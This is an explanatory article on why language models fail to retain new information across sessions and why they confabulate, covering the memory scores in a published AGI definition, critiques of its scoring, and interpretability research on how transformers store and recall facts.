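# Long-term memory in language models: why they do not keep what they learn, and why they confabulate

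## The two memory scores and how they were measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Long-term memory in a language model includes the ability to retain new information over time and the ability to recall stored information accurately when asked. Language models have had trouble with both. A user who explains her job to a chatbot on Monday may have to explain it again on Tuesday, and the same chatbot may give the wrong date of birth for a little-known person without expressing any doubt.

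Most of what a model can tell a user comes from its weights, or parameters. These are the numbers, many billions of them in larger systems, that determine how the model predicts the next word from the text it is given. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can write grammatically, name the capital of Peru and recount the plots of famous novels, although nobody entered this knowledge by hand. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further by the same method on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as sample conversations. After the model is released, its weights normally stay fixed, and it uses the same weights to answer every user.

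A model can also use information that is not in its weights if it is in the context window, the text the model can read at once. In a chat, the context window holds the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. The model can read all of this as it produces each new word, so it can use a name from the start of the conversation without any change to its weights. When a session (one continuous conversation) ends, the context is lost unless another program saves it as external memory (notes, logs or a database) and copies it back into the context window in a later session.

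Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and still have it in a later session. Long-term memory retrieval is the ability to recall stored knowledge fluently and accurately. Confabulation is stating something false as if recalling it. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented details without intending to deceive. AI researchers more often call the same behavior in a model "hallucination."

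### A test battery from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that AI companies and researchers use in different ways, as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. To measure this, it lists ten abilities worth ten points each, and a system with all hundred points would count as AGI. Storage and retrieval are two of the ten. The other eight are working memory, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematics, general knowledge, literacy, speed, processing images, and processing sound.

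The framework is a list of task descriptions with examples and some pass marks, not a fixed set of questions that a computer can grade. Anyone can carry out the tasks and judge the results by hand, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could arrive at somewhat different totals. They argue that using task descriptions makes the definition broader and more robust than a fixed dataset would, because testers can use the best tests available at the time.

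The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Its evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The top level of CHC is general ability, or *g*. The middle level contains the broad abilities, 17 of them by the count in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis of school and intelligence tests. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author of the AGI definition.

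CHC used to have a single broad ability for long-term memory, Glr, which psychologists later divided in two. Gl, which some call long-term storage and others learning efficiency, is the ability to get new information into memory and keep it there. Gr, or retrieval fluency, is how easily a person recalls what is already in memory. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* attributes the change to evidence that the two are distinct abilities. The Woodcock-Johnson V, a current intelligence test, gives each its own score. According to its publisher, Riverside Insights, the Gl score draws on a task of listening to short recorded stories and retelling them in as much detail as possible, and the Gr score draws on a task of producing words from memory.

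The division is reasonably well supported, though not settled. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, a study of how scores on such tests relate to one another, supported removing Gr from the old combined ability but raised questions about how well existing tests measure Gl. It also acknowledges that a group of researchers who give most weight to *g* have questioned whether the broad abilities are valid at all. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. That may be right, but factor analysis of human test results cannot show whether the same abilities are separate in a language model.

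### The storage tests

Hendrycks and colleagues match their storage score to Gl and divide its ten points among three kinds of memory. Associative memory, which links previously unconnected things, gets four points. Meaningful memory, which covers the gist of stories, films and past conversations, gets three. Verbatim memory, which reproduces something exactly, such as a phone number, a limerick or the layout of a circuit diagram, gets the other three.

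In all of these tests, the tester must ask the questions in a new session, separate from the one in which the model saw the material, and must switch off external tools such as internet search. The stated purpose is to keep working memory out of the result. Without a new session, a model could pass because the story was still in its context window. Most items also require a gap, often 48 hours' worth of experiences and sometimes a week's worth. The gap is measured by experience rather than clock time, so the model has to process a good deal of other material before the tester asks the question.

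In one sample item, the model reads a new 3,000-word short story with several characters and interlocking plots. After the 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester asks about the main events, the characters' motives and the central conflicts, and grades the answers on gist, not wording. This resembles the story task that psychologists give to people, but the story and the delay are longer. In another item, which has no obvious counterpart in human testing, a user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155 and that her height hasn't changed. A week's worth of experiences later, she asks for her body mass index, and the model passes if it uses the new weight without a reminder.

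The second item is harder than it looks because the model has to replace the old figure with the new one and recall it in response to a question that does not mention weight. Other items in the associative group are similar. The tester may teach the model a multi-step way of cleaning a certain type of dataset, then a week's worth of experiences later give it such a dataset and ask only that it clean it. An adult with a normal memory would find few of these tasks difficult, except perhaps recalling a word list, where the tester also counts false recalls.

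### The retrieval tests

The retrieval score is divided less evenly, with six of its ten points for fluency. These six points follow CHC's Gr closely and come from six short tasks worth one point each: listing ideas on a theme (uses for a pencil), rephrasing a thought in several ways, proposing solutions to a practical problem (getting a reluctant child to school), producing words that share a letter or a sound, naming pictured objects, and drawing as many different designs as possible. The usual time limit is 60 seconds, and the model earns the point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult.

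The remaining four points are for avoiding hallucination. The tester again switches off search and other tools, so the answers reflect what is in the weights. One sample question asks for the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa, and a good answer points that out. Another question attributes a famous line from John F. Kennedy's 1961 inaugural address to Winston Churchill's inaugural address of that year, and asks about the background to Churchill's speech. A third asks for the birthday of Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author, and tells the model to give it only if it knows.

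These questions test different skills. The Napoleon and Churchill questions contain a mistake, and a model might have accurate information about Napoleon's wars in its weights and still answer as if the mistake were true. The birthday question is straightforward and tests only whether the model has the date and, if not, whether it acknowledges that. The framework groups both kinds under one heading and scores them together.

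The pass mark comes from the second kind. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short, very specific factual questions from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. To pass, a model must have a hallucination rate below 5% on it without tools. The rule doesn't require any right answers, so if the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, a model that always replied "I don't know" would pass. The framework scores knowledge separately, and such a model would do badly there, so this is less of a defect than it sounds. But the four points still reward declining to guess at least as much as memory.

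The hallucination part of the battery has no counterpart in CHC. Hendrycks and colleagues name a narrow CHC ability that resembles each of the six fluency tasks, but they name none for hallucination. In CHC, retrieval fluency is how readily people produce words and ideas, with no special penalty for inventing a fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions of AGI, argues that CHC's standing in psychology is independent of the choices researchers later made in adapting the tests to machines and assigning the weights. Scoring hallucination is clearly one of those choices. It is sensible, since users care whether a model makes things up, but it is not based on the century of research on human intelligence.

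### Two zeros of different kinds

Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27 points out of 100 and its GPT-5 (2025) at 57. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, mathematics from 4 to 10 and auditory processing from 0 to 6, while the two memory scores stayed the same.

| Ability | Part | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Associative memory | 4 | 0 | 0 |
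| Storage | Meaningful memory | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Verbatim memory | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Fluency | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Retrieval | Avoiding hallucination | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both models got all of their retrieval points from fluency. The two fluency points they missed were probably for naming objects in a live slideshow and for drawing, since GPT-4 could not see or make images and GPT-5 handled images slowly and incompletely. Storage and retrieval together account for 16 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, and storage is the only one of the ten abilities on which it scored zero.

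The zero for storage follows from the rules of the test and the design of the models, so it can be derived without running the test. A model's output depends on its weights, the text in its context window and, where the software picks among likely words at random, chance. Suppose one copy of a model read the short story on Monday and a second copy never saw it. At the test, their weights are identical because nothing has changed them. Their contexts are also identical because the session is new and contains only the tester's question. The two copies therefore have the same probability of giving any particular answer, and the one that read the story can do no better than guess. The same is true of larger or more knowledgeable models. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes current models as "frozen" after training and as resetting with every new session. Khoja is also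 a co-author of the AGI definition.

To score above chance, a system would need something that lasts from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works. Long context windows and search tools can partly replace such a module, but Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", the use of one strength to cover for the absence of another.

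The zero for hallucination came about differently, because the models could have passed but missed a threshold on a continuous scale. A model that gives false answers to 6% of the SimpleQA questions gets the same zero as one that gives them to 60%. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions, far above the threshold, and that Claude models, from the rival company Anthropic, did so far less often and were approaching human rates. The published table includes no Claude models, so a reader who saw only the table could miss that developers differed a good deal on confabulation.

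This difference affects what to expect from further work. Khoja and Hiscott sort the obstacles to AGI into three classes: those that ordinary research and engineering will remove, those that need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and those that need a change as large as the arrival of the modern language model. They put hallucination in the first class, citing Anthropic's lower rates as evidence. They think storage is the only ability that needs a breakthrough, which they expect to be of the second class, and they call it the most uncertain of the gaps in both timing and solution. Their reasoning about hallucination seems sound as far as it goes, because if one company has already cut the rate substantially, then known methods can cut it. No company could show similar partial progress on the storage score, because a model with fixed weights cannot make any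 progress on that test.

### Disputes over the scoring

Within weeks of the paper's publication, critics criticized how it combines ten scores into one. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. The framework deducts ten points whether a system is slow or retains nothing, even though a slow system can still learn and reason, given time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience. Reynolds prefers to think of intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are a standard example, since their members share many traits that common ancestry and reproduction keep together. On this view, an evaluator should give more weight to the abilities that hold the others in place and check whether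 a system's abilities survive delay and disruption.

Reynolds's weights are meant to take the absence of memory more seriously, but applying them to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57 to about 64. Reynolds derives the weights mainly from *g*-loadings, which measure how strongly each ability goes along with general ability in people, and adds a smaller term for which abilities depend on which. In the illustrative result, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge 13%, and storage and retrieval only 7% each. Memory likely gets so little weight because *g*-loadings reflect differences among people, nearly all of whom can store new information to some degree, so the data contain little about what happens when that ability is missing altogether. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and concedes that human correlations are a stopgap until someone can run experiments on AI systems.

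His other proposal is more useful for memory. Reynolds complains that the framework takes a snapshot, testing each system once, and that one cannot tell from a snapshot whether an ability lasts. He proposes a durable learning index to fill the gap. The tester teaches the model a set of facts, procedures and concepts and checks at once that it has picked them up. The tester then returns after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a fresh session with no tools and nothing carried over. For each item and each delay one divides the later score by the immediate score, counts anything above 1 as 1, and averages the results:

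durable learning = average of min(1, later score ÷ immediate score)

A result of 1 means the model kept everything, and a result near 0 means it kept nothing. For a rough comparison, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week on this type of task.

The complaint about snapshots applies less to the storage battery than to the other nine, because Hendrycks and colleagues already require a new session and a delay for that battery. Reynolds's index adds the immediate check and the repeated measurement. The immediate check lets a tester distinguish a model that never took in the material from one that took it in and lost it. The three delays would show whether a system forgets gradually or all at once. A model with fixed weights would score near zero on the index, in agreement with the existing score. The index would become informative for systems that do store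 something, because a single pass or fail after 48 hours would leave out most of what a tester wants to know about them.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores as they are and attacks the averaging. With an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics makes up for a zero in storage. Fourati regards this as wrong in principle, on the ground that mental abilities depend on one another and the weakest of them limits the whole. His alternative is the generalized mean, which for scores s₁ to s₁₀ is

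[(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p at 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and at −1 the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati does not pick one value and instead averages the result over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then drops from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57 in the current version of the AGI paper.)

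Averaging can certainly hide a missing ability, as the size of the drop shows, but the exact figures deserve less trust. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive constant. Without that constant, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%, and a constant a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% in half. The measure is also extremely sensitive to changes in very low scores. In a hypothetical case Fourati gives, GPT-5's storage score rises from 0% to 30% and everything else stays the same. The ordinary average would gain three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16% to the mid-fifties. One can defend that increase as a fair reflection of how much a little memory is worth, but the formula fixes that value in advance, and nobody has measured it.

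Fourati also supports the lower figures with results from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on it, which is nearer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns and involve no memory across sessions, and two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues conceded much of this in the original paper. They chose equal weights because they did not want to assume that the abilities that matter most in people also matter most in machines, and they say other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total could mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90 overall but zero for storage, which would have "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. Most of the dispute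 does not matter for readers interested in memory, because the weights and the averaging affect only the total, not the zeros for storage and hallucination.

### Scores for newer models

Nobody appears to have published scores on this framework for any model released in 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a public dashboard that tracks the industry's overall progress toward AGI under this definition, but gives no breakdown by model. Researchers who need scores still use the old ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a frontier AI model from the 2025 table.

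The gap matters much more for the zero on hallucination than for the zero on storage. Any newer model whose weights stay fixed after release would score zero on the storage tests for the same reason GPT-5 did, however capable it is otherwise. The hallucination score could well be different by now, but only a new measurement against the 5% mark would show whether it is.

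## How a trained model stores facts and recalls them

GPT-5 scores zero for storing what a user tells it, but it can still say without search which city the Space Needle is in. No file records where in the weights such a fact is stored, so researchers have had to work out where it is and how a model retrieves it. They mostly do this by interfering with a model while it runs and checking which answers become wrong.

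### From question to answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates every vector in two steps. An attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward step, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector, so for any one token

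vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give every possible next token a probability.

A feed-forward step can work as a lookup table made of two matrices, or grids of weights. The first matrix compares the incoming vector with thousands of patterns and produces a high number for each one that matches. These numbers form the key. The second matrix turns the key into an output vector, the value, which the model adds to the token's vector. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified example. If one neuron responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and another stands for "in San Francisco", a single large weight between them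 is enough to encode where the bridge is.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where the lookup happens in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

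Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. The position makes sense because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first place where the model has the whole name. When Meng and colleagues restored only feed-forward outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject. To test this, they altered one matrix so that the key for a subject led to a new value, such as one that placed the Space Needle in Paris. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard benchmark.

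In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the rest of the recall process in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and described it in three steps.

1. While the model processes the subject's last token, early feed-forward layers load its vector with material related to the subject. For "Iron Man", the words that the vector pointed to most strongly included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
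2. Attention copies the relation (in the Seattle example, "is in downtown") to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token picks the matching attribute out of the subject's vector and carries it over.

Each step has its own evidence. By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words the subject's vector pointed to most strongly were related to the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the last token's attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered that probability by up to 60%, and this effect came at later layers. The third step has to select the right attribute, which beforehand ranked about 1,000th among the words the subject's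 vector pointed to. In 68% of queries, an attention step put it first.

### Corrections to the lookup account

This account is still a reasonable first approximation, but later work has weakened the idea that each fact is stored in one specific place. Geva and colleagues had already found that attention stores some facts. Each attention step is made up of parallel units called heads. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of one head already linked the subject to the attribute.

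*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of four mechanisms rather than a single lookup. Given a sentence that says an athlete "plays the sport of", some attention heads respond to the athlete's name and raise the probability of many things associated with that person, relevant or not. Other heads respond to the word "sport" and raise the probability of sports in general, without favoring the right one. A third group responds to both, and feed-forward layers also contribute. No single mechanism does as well as all four together. The right sport ends up with the highest probability because most of the contributions raise it.

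The Paris edit also turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. If causal tracing finds where a fact is, it should predict which layer is best to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this and found almost no relationship. Beyond what the choice of layer explained, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. An edit can evidently work well in a layer where tracing found little sign of the fact.

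Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, suggest that an edit succeeds when it hits a stage the computation needs, wherever the fact itself may be. They call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They took 2,000 facts that each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, could complete, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. At chosen layers they swapped in the vectors from the same sentence about someone else, such as Bill Gates, and searched for a smallest set of layers that still produced "German". The subject's vector was usually ready early, by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. It nearly always needed several layers, but could skip some in between in 33% of LLaMA's cases and 79% of Qwen's. In about four-fifths of cases, a second,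 larger set of layers deeper in the network could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that this second route appeared only when they intervened, and that a model running normally may never use it.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for single neurons that respond to one person or place, and found candidates for 200 popular names, mostly in the earliest layers. The effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models. Reversing and amplifying the output of Qwen's Barack Obama neuron cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers also removed the name from questions the model could answer and activated that subject's neuron instead. This put a right answer among the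 model's top five guesses 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another subject's neuron.

The two findings are compatible if the neuron identifies the subject and the facts about that subject are spread over the layers that follow. The same neuron responded to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, which fits this explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traced recall to early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, even in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

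### Room in the weights

A model has a limited number of weights, or parameters, so it can store only a limited amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a series of controlled experiments on small models. They trained models on facts in a fixed form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), from datasets whose information content they could calculate. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. They still stored this much after Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each weight to 8 bits. The two researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

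Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. The lower figure is probably the better guide to facts, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model could use in other tasks, while a model that memorizes a random string only has to repeat it. Both figures are close to what we would expect from theory. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that, in several studies, trained models stored facts at the best rate mathematically possible, up to a constant factor.

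For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower figure gives

8 billion parameters × 2 bits = 16 billion bits

16 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2 billion bytes, or about 2 gigabytes

At 3.6 bits the result is 3.6 gigabytes. The 3,000-word story in Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test is roughly 18 kilobytes of plain text, less than a hundred-thousandth of the smaller total. So lack of room alone does not explain the score of zero for storage.

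A model's capacity is limited, though. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full, and a model trained on trillions of words may well be full by the time it is released. A new fact would then have to share weights with older ones, which is one reason to expect that adding it could damage them. A model of this size also could not hold every recorded fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

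### Facts a model can recite but not use

A model can store a fact in its weights and still be unable to use it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and grew up in Princeton. The researchers trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. This ensured that the models had not seen the test questions before, whereas a commercial model's training data may include test questions from the internet.

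When the training data contained only one version of each biography, the models learned to reproduce the text but answered few or none of the questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when each biography appeared several times in different words, or with its sentences in a different order. Varying the biographies of only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else.

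To see why, they trained simple programs to read a person's details from the model's internal vectors. When the model had trained on varied versions of each biography, the programs could read the birth date from the vectors of the person's name. When it had trained on a single version, the date was spread over the other words of the biography, so the model could produce it only after going through the sentences that preceded it in training. This fits the route that Geva and colleagues traced. To answer a question, the model has to get from the subject's name to the attribute, and a model that has memorized a text as one long string may never have formed that link.

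It also matters when a model sees the questions. Models that saw questions and answers about half of the people during the original training, mixed in with the biographies, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one version of each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore advise developers to rewrite rare but important material in many forms before training, because fine-tuning is often too late. Their models were tiny by current standards, with at most 682 million parameters, and the biographies were far more uniform than real text. The experiment shows that a model can memorize a fact without being able to recall it, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

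### The reversal curse

A model that easily recalls a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and worded each one in 30 ways without changing that order.

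| Order in the fine-tuning text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Using more data, trying other model families and adding examples of facts stated both ways made no difference. But a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its context window, so the failure is in what training stores in the weights, not in the model's ability to make the logical inference.

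The same failure occurs in a milder form with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with invented people. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, although Berglund and colleagues found the same gap in Meta's Llama models, which had no such training. The reversed question also starts from a much more obscure name, which would make it harder anyway.

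The lookup account would explain the reversal curse. The key comes from whatever the text mentions first, and training adjusts the weights so that this key brings up what follows. This does not create a key for *Abyssal Melodies* that leads back to Hawthorne. If this account is right, training models differently should help, and two studies found that it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained only to predict the next word, with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. On a reversed task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and greatly improved reversed recall.

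Allen-Zhu and Li found that models in the style of BERT, an older design that fills in missing words using the words on both sides instead of predicting the next word, mostly could not answer even the forward questions about the biographies they were trained on. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) concludes that language models of any size cannot search their knowledge in reverse, and therefore cannot serve as databases.

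### Empty shelves or lost keys

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a current model fails to recall a fact that is in its weights. When a model answers a question wrongly, the fact may be absent from the weights (an empty shelf), or it may be there but the model may fail to retrieve it (a lost key). An ordinary accuracy score counts both as errors.

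Their method requires access only to a model's answers, not its weights. They call a fact encoded if the model can produce it in a context close to the one where the fact appeared in training. The tester gives the model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact, and the model passes if it can either continue the sentence correctly or answer a question about what comes next. The test for knowing a fact is stricter. The model must correctly answer four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed, with one question in each pair worded like the article and the other worded more naturally. For example, one article says that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To know this fact, a model must name Paterson when asked about the band and name the band when asked about Paterson.

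For every question the researchers collected eight responses and computed

grade = correct responses ÷ (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A grade above 0.5 counts as success. The formula leaves out partial answers and refusals, which made up less than 5% of responses. A second model marked the responses, and two different markers agreed on 98.2% of a sample.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each, the other four being multiple-choice versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro built it from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, and a filter based on web search discarded any fact whose questions had more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models with and without thinking, which is intermediate text a model writes before it answers, and collected about 4.5 million responses. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not get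 credit for working out the answer. Each fact falls into one of five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts for four of the models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Not encoded and not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, and known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
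| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%, which differs slightly from its per-model figures.) GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded only 92.1%, so not every leading model reaches 95%. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model had encoded more facts, so there were more it could fail to recall.

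Models had the most trouble with rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This pattern fits the results from the invented biographies, since an obscure fact is likely to appear in few wordings, though page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training data. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Changing the wording without changing the direction had no detectable effect on any model. These facts probably appear in many forms across the internet, unlike a biography that exists in one version.

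Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, at least in models trained to think. It helped most where recall was weakest, and cut GPT-5's gap between directions from 9 points to 2. These gains are surprising because none of the questions needs several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations: that thinking makes answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck; that the model deduces the answer from other facts; and that the extra text helps it recall the fact itself. Luck does not fit the results, because thinking made the models trained to use it more consistently right on the same question. Deduction should also work for facts that are not encoded, but thinking recovered at most 20% of those. This favors the third explanation without proving it, since a model that lacks a fact probably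 lacks related facts as well. Concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues (2026), which the paper cites, also found that thinking improves recall, partly because the intermediate text primes the answer.

### How much follows from the Wikipedia results

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not encoding, is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in the best models. This is probably right for the facts in their benchmark, which are fairly prominent and come from Wikipedia, one of the sources developers are most likely to include in training. More obscure facts may simply be absent from the weights, such as the birthday of a little-known researcher, which Hendrycks and colleagues ask for in their test. The 95–98% figure applies only to the facts in this benchmark, not to everything a user might ask.

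Judging encoding from behavior can also overcount what a model has stored, because the opening of an article, typically about 100 words, may help it guess a fact it never stored. The researchers tried to select facts that nobody could guess from the context, and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, produced only 14% of them, so the openings do not reveal most answers. But larger models guess better, so some of the facts they appear to encode may be good guesses. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the leading models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts. This is stronger evidence against lucky guesses than against well-informed ones. The method can also miss a fact that is in the weights but appears in neither task.

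The definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Under this rule, GPT-5 did not know about 35% of its encoded facts, but on the questions in the original direction alone it failed on only 17%. Roughly half of the encoded facts it did not know were ones it could state in the usual order. The 35% figure may therefore overstate the problem for someone who wants a chatbot to answer ordinary questions.

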